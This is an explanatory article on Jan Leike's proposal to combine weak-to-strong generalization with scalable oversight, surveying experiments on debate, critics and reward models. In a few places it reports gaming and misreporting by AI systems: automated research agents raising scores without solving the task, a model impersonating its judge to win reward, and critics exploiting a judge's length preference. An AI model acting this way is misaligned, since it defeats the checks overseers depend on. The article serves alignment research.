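# Jan Leike on combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight

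## Leike's case for using two methods to supervise stronger models

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The usual methods depend on people judging what a model does, so they become unreliable once a model does things that people cannot judge. Jan Leike addressed this problem in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a December 2023 post on his blog, "Musings on the Alignment Problem". At the time, he led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The post argues that two lines of research complement each other. Scalable oversight improves the judgments that people give, and weak-to-strong generalization (W2SG) gets a capable model to learn the right thing from judgments that are still partly wrong.

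Leike published the post within days of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a research paper he co-authored. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), is dated 14 December 2023. The post appears to be from the second half of that month, since Leike calls the paper "our latest" and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites the post under 2023. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, where he has continued to work on both methods.

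### Where human feedback runs out

Developers mainly align language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of a language model's outputs they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model.

The procedure depends on the first step. If people prefer a wrong answer because it sounds right, the reward model learns that preference, and the main model learns to give answers that sound right. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

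The volume of AI work makes supervision even harder. In a July 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike imagined AI systems doing as much alignment research as millions of people. Humans could not review all of it, and they would miss important bugs in the part they did review.

### Better labels, or a better student

Scalable oversight is meant to repair the first step. Leike described it to Filan as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. One is recursive reward modeling (RRM), which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. Suppose an AI system writes some code, and a second system, trained to write critiques, points out a bug. People are bad at finding bugs, but they can often confirm one that they are shown, so they judge the code more accurately. Developers train the next system on those better judgments, and people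 then use that system to help them judge something harder.

In RRM, the agent does the whole task, and only the evaluation is split into parts. Leike made this point in a LessWrong comment listed with his post *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, describing a process in which one system proposes a plan, another names the plan's largest weakness, and a person decides whether it really is a weakness. Task decomposition splits the work itself until each piece is small enough for a person to check. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. As Burns and colleagues note, these methods all need some helpful structure in the task. Either the task can be split into pieces, or checking it is easier than doing it.

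In weak-to-strong generalization, developers fine-tune a large pretrained model (the strong student) on labels from a less capable source (the weak supervisor). They don't try to improve the labels, but hope that the student ends up more accurate than them. The supervisor in the experiments is a small model, though Leike eventually wants it to be a human.

It isn't obvious that this should work, since the student is nominally trained to copy the supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues hope the labels only have to bring out what the student has already learned. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should already have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. In Leike's example, people label answers to questions they can judge, with some errors, and the model learns the concept "true" and applies it to questions they can't judge.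 Burns and colleagues did find students that outperformed their supervisors, though they fell well short of the same models trained on correct labels.

In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan and co-authors distinguish the two methods by which part of the training process they change. Scalable oversight makes the overseer more capable than the system it oversees, which restores the usual situation in machine learning, where the labeler knows more than the model. Weak-to-strong methods leave the overseer weak and try to improve what the stronger model learns from its labels, perhaps through a simple change to the training objective.

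Leike writes that scalable oversight and W2SG "could each solve the same problem in isolation" if they worked perfectly. If scalable oversight failed and W2SG worked really well, developers could rely on W2SG alone to align superhuman models, and the reverse is also true. In practice, Leike, who helped develop both methods, expects developers to use them together. He sketches eight possible arrangements and expects the best way to combine the methods to depend on engineering details. His post offers no experiment in which a combination beats either method alone.

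Each method has a weakness that gives a reason to add the other. Filan suggested to Leike that developers using RRM might accidentally train an assistant to write critiques that merely sound good, and that people using that assistant would then train the next one to the same false standard. Leike called the concern valid and said that experiments would have to measure how large the effect is. W2SG requires what Leike calls a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can check. He did not always give the two methods equal weight. In another of the LessWrong comments, he guessed that scalable oversight would do "a lot of the heavy lifting" for models that do alignment research at roughly human level, and that generalization from easy problems to hard ones would be one of several other core pieces.

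### Are there two methods at all?

Some readers think the pairing is a category error because W2SG is not a method that a developer could apply alongside debate. The paper introduced the weak-to-strong setup as an analogy, in which a small model supervises a large one so that researchers can study today what will happen when people supervise superhuman systems. On this reading, W2SG is either a laboratory model of the supervision problem or the name of an effect that sometimes appears in training. In some of the proposed combinations, the weak-to-strong part does seem to add little, since people label data with AI help, train a powerful model on the labels, and hope that it generalizes well.

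The literature supports the complaint about terms. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the design of protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. That definition is broad enough to include W2SG, while Leike's, AI help for human evaluators, excludes it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both list W2SG under scalable oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) does the reverse, treating scalable oversight as one approach to W2SG.

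Researchers use "weak-to-strong generalization" for an experimental setup, for an effect, and for techniques that strengthen the effect. This ambiguity does little damage to Leike's argument, which needs only the techniques. Burns and colleagues tested several. One adds a term to the training objective that encourages the student to make confident predictions, without changing the supervisor's labels. A developer can combine it with debate, which changes the judge's labels and can leave the objective as it is.

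Radhakrishnan and co-authors call the approaches "orthogonal", yet they want researchers to treat them as a single research direction. They argue that researchers should mix the two freely and compare any technique they propose of one sort with baselines of the other sort or with a hybrid. They also describe a common test, at least for models that are not scheming against their overseers. Researchers pick a domain where they know the right answers, withhold those answers from training, and see which protocol gets the best performance out of the model. This test can score any protocol, so it mostly doesn't matter how the two approaches are defined.

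They say the two methods were studied separately for practical reasons. Scalable oversight experiments need a weak model that can at least follow basic instructions, while generalization experiments are most interesting when the gap in capability is large. In 2023 researchers could hardly have both. The weakest supervisor in OpenAI's paper was trained with about as much compute as GPT-2, a 2019 model far too limited to take part in a debate or use a critique. This was a limit of the models available at the time, not a reason to keep the methods separate permanently.

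### The plan that the argument serves

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. It gave the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then and four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little human help, and hand the problem over to it.

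Burns and colleagues set out a four-step plan. Developers first need a model capable enough to automate alignment research. They then align it with the most scalable techniques available, including RLHF, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training. Next, they validate the result with their best evaluation tools, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Finally, they use a large amount of compute to have the model work out how to align much smarter systems. Leike's argument for combining methods concerns the second step. The first model that can do this research will probably be superhuman in some important respects, so Burns and colleagues think RLHF is unlikely to be enough to align it.

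Filan asked what would be left for an AI alignment researcher to solve if developers could already align it, since original alignment research takes creativity, planning, and a very good understanding of how AI systems go wrong. Leike answered that the system can be useful without long-run goals, because people can give it small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper or writing the code for it, and piece the results together. Filan still had some doubts, since choosing the next experiment well seems to require understanding the whole research program. Leike agreed that the system needs that context but thought a prompt could supply it, while training would reward each suggestion only for whether it looks good to a person. The plan therefore still depends on whether people, with help, can judge research.

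In the post, Leike admits that the automated researcher might fail because aligning superintelligence could be too difficult or even impossible. But he argues that in the medium term the plan should do at least as well as any effort driven by human researchers, because the model, by assumption, outperforms them at the relevant tasks, and developers can scale it up much more easily than a group of people.

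### Four orders of magnitude

Leike uses orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective pretraining compute to measure how far beyond human level the second step has to reach. Each OOM is a tenfold increase in training compute, adjusted for efficiency. He places the superhuman models that the team's techniques target less than roughly 4 OOMs (a factor of 10,000) beyond human-level models, and superintelligence more than 10 OOMs (a factor of ten billion) beyond them. The models in the weak-to-strong experiments span about 7 OOMs.

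The distinction matters because present-day techniques only have to work for the first 4 OOMs, and the automated researcher handles the rest. This requires somewhat superhuman models to exist for long enough to finish the work before superintelligence arrives, and Burns and colleagues list such a gradual transition among their assumptions.

Leike then divides the 4 OOMs of compute among the methods. He assumes that naive W2SG, which is plain fine-tuning on weak labels, contributes only 1. Because evaluating work is easier than producing it, there should be at least 1 to 2 more. That leaves 1 to 2 OOMs for scalable oversight or other techniques.

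He calls the numbers mostly illustrative and the 4 a rough educated guess with sizeable error bars. The budget also assumes that each method starts where another leaves off, so that their contributions add up. This may not hold, because scalable oversight also exploits the ease of evaluation. To avoid counting that advantage twice, one has to read the middle item as what people gain when they judge unaided, and the last as what AI assistance adds.

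Some data supports the middle item. In a footnote, Leike reports that in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, the gap between what the company's contract workers could write and what they could evaluate was about 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The budget's figure of 1 to 2 is more cautious. But these workers were generalists handling everyday customer requests, which differ from alignment research. Leike told Filan that experts disagree a good deal about which research directions are promising.

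His evidence that evaluation is also easier than generation in research is mostly personal. He writes that he probably wouldn't have come up with the weak-to-strong approach, but that once Collin Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw it was worth pursuing. This example is little evidence of whether people would avoid accepting bad ideas. Leike granted in the LessWrong comments that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written alignment proposals from those that only look good. He added that "we're in pretty big trouble" if evaluating such proposals turns out to be no easier than generating them.

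The 4-OOM estimate is also hard to trust because AI models have uneven skills. GPT-4, the leading model when Leike wrote, would beat any human at a trivia quiz but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperforms human alignment researchers at every relevant task, including the ones it finds hardest, will probably be far ahead of them on many others. Leike concedes that such a model might well be more than 4 OOMs away, and that developers had no real technique for controlling which skills a model has. They pretrain one very large model and deal with whatever skills it has. If the true distance were 6 OOMs, and W2SG and evaluation still covered as many as before, scalable oversight would have to cover 3 to 4, at least twice as much as under the original estimate.

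Leike has since described a nearer target in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026. He writes that the job is to build a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Human researchers could understand such a model's work because it falls within their own expertise, so the first handover might use little of the 4-OOM budget. He adds that supervising models whose actions people no longer understand is still an unsolved problem.

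## What weak-to-strong training does and how well it works

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalization by training a large language model on labels from a small one. They knew the correct answers, so they could measure how much of the large model's ability the weak labels brought out.

The researchers first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. The weak supervisor then labeled examples it had not seen in training. On the language tasks, each label was a probability, such as 0.7 that an answer is correct. Next, the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with correct supervision.

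The three accuracies give the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it matches the ceiling model, which learned from correct labels. PGR doesn't measure the size of the gap, so 0.5 could mean a gain of 15 points of accuracy or only one.

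### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task.

The first was a set of 22 language datasets, which Burns and colleagues turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given answer to a science question is correct. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. They summarize the result for GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor as recovering about half the gap, although their median for the smallest supervisor and the largest student was only about 25%.

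In the chess puzzles, the model sees the moves that led to a position and has to give the best next move. When supervisor and student were close in size, PGR could exceed 40%. With the smallest supervisors it was near zero, and for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew, which is a problem for a method that is supposed to work on ever larger models. Training on labels from very weak supervisors even made some students worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

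Results were worst in reward modeling, where the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Yet this is the most important use for Leike's plan, because RLHF depends on the reward model.

### Letting the student disagree

Plain fine-tuning penalizes the student for every disagreement with the supervisor, including those where the student is right. Burns and colleagues offset this with the added confidence term, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss. The full training objective is:

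L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that an answer is correct, w is the supervisor's probability, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. The formula is equivalent to training the student toward a single target, (1 − α) · w + α · f̂.

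Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's probability down toward 0.3. If the student's prediction is instead rounded up to 1 and given a weight α of 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly.

The student could just confirm whatever it believed at the start, so Burns and colleagues give the weak labels some influence first by starting α at 0 and raising it over the first 20% of training. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as correct. This works because they had balanced their datasets between the two answers, and they say this step is practical only for classification with few categories.

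With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods on smaller models and on eight of the datasets, so tuning alone doesn't explain the result for GPT-4. When the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues wrote that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data", which is where Leike most needs an improvement.

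In chess, weak-to-strong training worked well when the student was slightly larger than its supervisor but badly when it was much larger, so Burns and colleagues increased the model size in steps. The supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which labeled new puzzles for a larger one, which in turn labeled puzzles for the final student. This bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

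For reward modeling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply people had preferred. This generative finetuning added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR. Combined with stopping the training at the best possible moment, it brought PGR to 30–40%. But finding that moment required correct labels, which a developer would not have. Humans or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text itself may also have helped the student.

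### Where the gain comes from

Whether a student can outperform its supervisor depends a lot on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues showed this with labels of equal accuracy but different errors. In one test, they flipped correct labels at random. The student had no pattern of errors to learn, so it learned the pattern in the correct labels and became far more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In another, they built the supervisor from a subset of the student's own internal features, so the student could reproduce every mistake, and it improved very little on the supervisor.

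Small language models, as supervisors, fall somewhere between these extremes. Their students agreed with them more often than they were right, so the students had copied some of their errors. In reward modeling with a large gap, a student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data as it started to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. This is encouraging for the method, though it may only mean that small models' errors are hard for large models to predict.

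To test what happens when copying is easy, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt and asked what the student thought. The student could then match its training labels perfectly by repeating that answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

I would not dismiss this as an artificial case, and neither did Burns and colleagues.

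"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concedes a real difference between its experiment and the problem the experiment stands for, which it calls imitation saliency. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human text and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. Under human supervision, such a model might give the answer its supervisor would give instead of the better one it knows. The student models in the experiment had no such practice at predicting their supervisors, which were small language models, so the results may overstate how well the method would work on future models.

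The other difference they concede is pretraining leakage. GPT-4 learned from human-written text that very likely included questions much like those in the tests, along with good answers. The weak labels only had to bring out something the student had already seen people do. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human text like this and might be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues partly address this with an image recognition experiment, in which they used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a model whose pretraining had included no labels. The student reached 64.2%, against 74.9% with correct labels, for a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect does not require a student that has already seen the task done, but this was an ordinary classification task, not a superhuman one.

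The student also needs to have the right concept already. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that fine-tuning a strong model on weak labels makes such a concept easier to extract from the model's internal activations, even though many of the labels are wrong. They used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to the activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels.

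Related work shows that elicitation can fail when the concept is not prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents an algorithm that trains a model without outside labels. It did no better than chance on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, because a model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Weak labels would give at least some information about such a preference, so W2SG is less prone to this failure. But in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested both label-free training and training on labeled easy examples, using datasets in which another feature was more prominent than truth, the classes were unbalanced, or some questions had no clear answer. No method did reliably well on any of these three challenges.

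### How weak can the supervisor be?

Theory suggests that the student's advantage has a limit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies simple two-layer neural networks in which the first layer is random and only the second learns. The teacher has few units and the student has many. Even without pretraining, the student can outperform the teacher whose labels it learns from, provided that training stops early, because it learns the broad pattern in the labels before it learns the teacher's errors.

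However, the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's error does. Medvedev and colleagues proved this for a much broader class of models, including students with better features than the teacher's. In a follow-up, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) showed that the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01, a large improvement, while a teacher with an error of 0.9 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.81.

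If something like this holds for language models, it supports Leike's case for working on the labels as well. Halving the supervisor's error from 0.2 to 0.1 would quarter the student's best possible error, from 0.04 to 0.01. It is not clear that it does hold, because the student in this theory starts from zero, with no knowledge of the task, while GPT-4 starts with a good deal of relevant knowledge. Burns and colleagues even built GPT-4's classification layer from the weights it already used to output "0" and "1".

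### Better results on open models

Researchers have since come much closer to the ceiling on some tasks. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activations, whether its answer is correct. They then keep only the weak labels that the network rates most likely to be correct. Burns and colleagues had tried a simpler filter, keeping the labels the supervisor was most confident about, and found that it helped only when the labels were very bad.

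In one test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion on multiple-choice questions. The larger model reached 87.1% with filtered labels and 87.0% with correct ones. Filtered labels did significantly worse than correct labels in only two of eight model pairs. The method needs correct labels for some related dataset, and it transfers poorly across task formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer could use it for alignment research only if people could reliably answer some similar questions.

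The same test shows why a high PGR can mislead. The supervisor was right 52.6% of the time, but the student already scored 79.4% before any training. The formula of Burns and colleagues would give that untrained student a PGR of 0.78, though it had learned nothing from the weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring progress from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. On that measure, unfiltered weak labels recovered about 87% of the gain from correct labels, and filtered ones recovered all of it.

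The most striking PGR so far comes from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, much like the reward modeling on which OpenAI's student models had done badly.

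Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which probably inflated their PGR. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

Tests on new data are therefore better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at checking answers to math problems and 0.47 at checking code, which is still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

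Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies people found helpful. The method, which had scored 0.78 on the original chat task, asks the untrained strong model for its own preference in several ways, uses the answers to estimate how far to trust each weak label, and trains the student on the corrected labels. On Sonnet 4 it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too slight to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking for preferences was too crude, because the model had to choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first.

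## How the two methods can be combined and what experiments found

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike lists eight ways to use the two methods together. They fall into four groups according to which method feeds, extends or checks the other.

In two of the eight, oversight produces the labels and W2SG trains on them. With RRM, an AI assistant helps people compare a model's outputs. Developers then use their best W2SG technique to train their most powerful model as a reward model on the resulting preferences, and train agents against it. With debate, people judge debates between AI systems, and the strong model learns from their verdicts to judge new debates. Radhakrishnan and co-authors suggest a variant of RRM in which raters also state how confident they are. Developers would train the reward model only on the confident ratings, or on all of them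 with a confidence term like the one Burns and colleagues used.

Three more combinations use W2SG inside an oversight procedure, or before or after one. In task decomposition, a model splits a task into pieces until it can't split them further, and a reward model trained with W2SG on human preferences scores the work on each piece. Developers could also apply W2SG directly to the model that does the work, starting from human demonstrations, and then use that model in an oversight procedure. Or they could reverse the order and apply W2SG to a model trained with oversight, though Leike doesn't say what labels W2SG would use in that case.

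Researchers could also use the two methods for different tasks. They would use scalable oversight for whatever people can judge with help, and W2SG where checking an answer is no easier than producing it, where labels are very scarce, or where the model encounters situations unlike those in its training.

The remaining two combinations use one method to check the results of the other. Developers could train a model with oversight and then score its behavior with a reward model trained by W2SG on human labels. Or they could train an agent against such a reward model, then have the agent help people search for problems in its own work. Either check is limited by how independent it is of the method it checks. For example, a reward model built from human labels may miss the same things that people missed during training.

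### A coding task from start to finish

Suppose developers want an agent that writes database software, and they choose the RRM version. They ask a model for a program that removes duplicate customer records, and it writes two candidates. A reviewer working alone prefers program A because it is shorter. An AI critic then points out that A deletes one of any two customers who share a name. The reviewer tests A on records for two different customers named John Smith, confirms the bug, and picks program B.

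The reviewer can still mislabel a comparison if the critic misses a bug, or if it reports one that doesn't exist and the reviewer believes it. Suppose the reviewer would mislabel 250 of 1,000 comparisons alone, but only 150 with the critic's help. Of those 150 errors, 100 are random. In the other 50, the reviewer prefers a program that fails when two people use the database at once, a kind of bug the critic never notices.

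Next, developers train their strongest model on the 1,000 labels. The resulting reward model gives every program a score, r. In the standard approach, which *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also uses for weak-to-strong reward models, the difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that the reviewer prefers one program to the other:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

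If B scores 2 and A scores 1, the predicted chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the reviewers' choices, and a W2SG technique such as the confidence term lets the model keep its own prediction where a label looks wrong. The model can probably ignore most of the 100 slips, since nothing in the programs predicts them. The other 50 errors follow a rule that the model may learn, which is that failures under simultaneous use don't matter. The confidence term can also lead the model to override a correct label when its own prediction is confident but wrong.

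Finally, the agent writes new programs, and reinforcement learning trains it to get high scores. Handling simultaneous users takes extra code, and the agent may stop writing that code if the reward model doesn't penalize leaving it out. A flaw in 5% of the labels could then appear in most of the agent's programs. Leike notes that his team had not yet studied how well a reward model trained with W2SG stays accurate when an agent is optimized against it.

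### Early tests with small models

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used science exam questions, where the supervisor judges whether a proposed answer is correct. They tested ensembles and oversight on different models, so the effect of each can be seen separately.

Sang and colleagues tested ensembles of GPT-2 models without oversight. They trained many copies of the smallest GPT-2 on random resamples of the data and combined their predictions, which raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. The accuracy of the student model rose from 65.9% to 67.8% when it was the next larger GPT-2, but stayed at 68.2% when it was the largest.

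Oversight required a supervisor that could follow instructions, so the researchers switched to a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters to stand in for the human. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both assistant and student. When the assistant wrote background information about each question, label accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the student's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 84.8%. Ensembling 11 runs of this procedure raised the student's accuracy to 85.1%. Oversight therefore accounted for 2.2 points of the student's 2.5-point gain, and ensembling accounted for the other 0.3.

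Debate made the results slightly worse. After three rounds between two copies of the larger model, the labels were 66.7% accurate and the student was 82.2% accurate. In one case, the supervisor correctly rejected "hydrogen" as what organic chemistry studies, but accepted it after reading the debate. Sang and colleagues suspect that the supervisor was too small a model to handle the longer text.

Even where oversight worked, improving the labels by 7 points improved the student by only 2, probably because the student was already correcting some of the label mistakes that oversight fixed. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyze this effect for linear students, which learn only the errors that fit patterns they can represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also prove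 that unlabeled data, however plentiful, can't always show which supervisors a student should learn from, so some correct labels are needed.

Fine-tuning a language model isn't linear, so these results may not carry over exactly. But they suggest that a critic is most useful when it removes mistakes that the student would otherwise copy, like the 50 in the coding example. They give another reason to doubt that the contributions in Leike's budget can simply be added together.

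### Debate before labeling

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had more success with debate, using a larger supervisor. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers over three turns. The supervisor, Qwen-7B, learned from correct labels to judge answers using the debate transcript. It then labeled new questions, and a Qwen-14B student trained on those labels. Lang and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of four supervisors, which read either the same debate or different debates about the same question.

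They used four of OpenAI's language tasks: science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA) and chat preferences (AnthropicHH). The student's PGR was:

| Source of the labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, no debate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| One supervisor with a debate | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
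| Four supervisors, same debate | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Four supervisors, different debates | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

A single debate added at most 0.09, and most of the improvement came from pooling supervisors that had read different debates. Lang and colleagues did not test an ensemble without debate, so some of the improvement may come from pooling varied supervisors rather than from the arguments.

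The PGRs also make the effect look bigger than it was. The supervisor and the ceiling model were only 2 to 4 points apart, and the best version beat plain weak labels by 0.6 to 1.1 points of accuracy. On the chat preferences, even the model trained on correct labels scored 50.8%, about chance, so the PGR of 0.70 there means very little.

A full test of the combination would compare four student models, trained on labels made with or without oversight, and with or without a special W2SG technique. Lang and colleagues tested three of these, but not the one Leike proposed, which applies the best available W2SG technique to the improved labels. They tried the confidence term only on labels made without debate, where it did not help overall, and used plain fine-tuning on the debate labels. Their models were also probably too close in size for the confidence term to help much.

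### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains some of the earlier mixed results from debate. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming problems and logic puzzles. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the first model defended its solution and there was no critic.

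Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models. Macro-F1 averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In those three pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, without rejecting many more correct ones. This kind of improvement is what the coding example needs, because every approved bug trains the reward model to accept the bug.

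The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and their judges mostly summarized the critic's argument instead of checking it. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one.

Their June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds math problems and reports gains in five of eight pairings. One of the new gains is doubtful, because on math gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The critic seems only to have offset the harm from the solver's defense of its own solution. A stronger Qwen judge did score higher with debate (0.690) than with the solution alone (0.641).

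Even judges that benefit from a critic may rely on it too much. On one set of problems, the stronger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accept the critic's verdict without checking it. If so, the critic's consistent errors end up in the labels, and students copy consistent errors most easily.

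Elasky and colleagues measured the verdicts but did not train a model on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on math problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge, and its verdicts served directly as the reward, without a separate reward model.

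When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to win approval with tricks such as inserting text that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, in which a critic was trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on correct answers gave 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered 45% of the gap, but they measure the gap from the 72.6% reached without debate. The usual performance gap recovered (PGR) measure starts from the judge's own accuracy, which was 66.7%. By that measure, the model recovered about 56% of the gap without debate and 76% with it.

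This is better evidence for combining the methods than the labeling tests, because the benefit survived training. Getting that benefit took some care, though, because without a word limit the critic learned to win with long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. Rebuttals, which had added nothing in the labeling tests, helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to short answers.

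### Critiques instead of labels

A weak supervisor might help more by giving advice than by judging answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles of RRM. The strong model answers, the weak model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. Training then teaches the strong model to answer without a critique as it would after reading one.

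With Phi-4-mini as the critic, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On science questions, the score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% with a smaller pair of Qwen models. Both higher scores come from the best point in training, and the science score had fallen to 39.3% by the end.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the critic. Before any training, Jin and colleagues gave Phi-4 sixteen attempts at each IFEval task, and it solved 77.8% of the tasks at least once. When Phi-4 revised each answer after reading a critique from Phi-4-mini, this rose to 90.8%. But it still reached 88.0% when they chose a critique that had made an answer worse, when one existed, and reused it for all sixteen attempts. Most of the gain on IFEval may therefore come from having a second try. The critique mattered more on the science questions, where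 the harmful critiques eliminated the entire gain.

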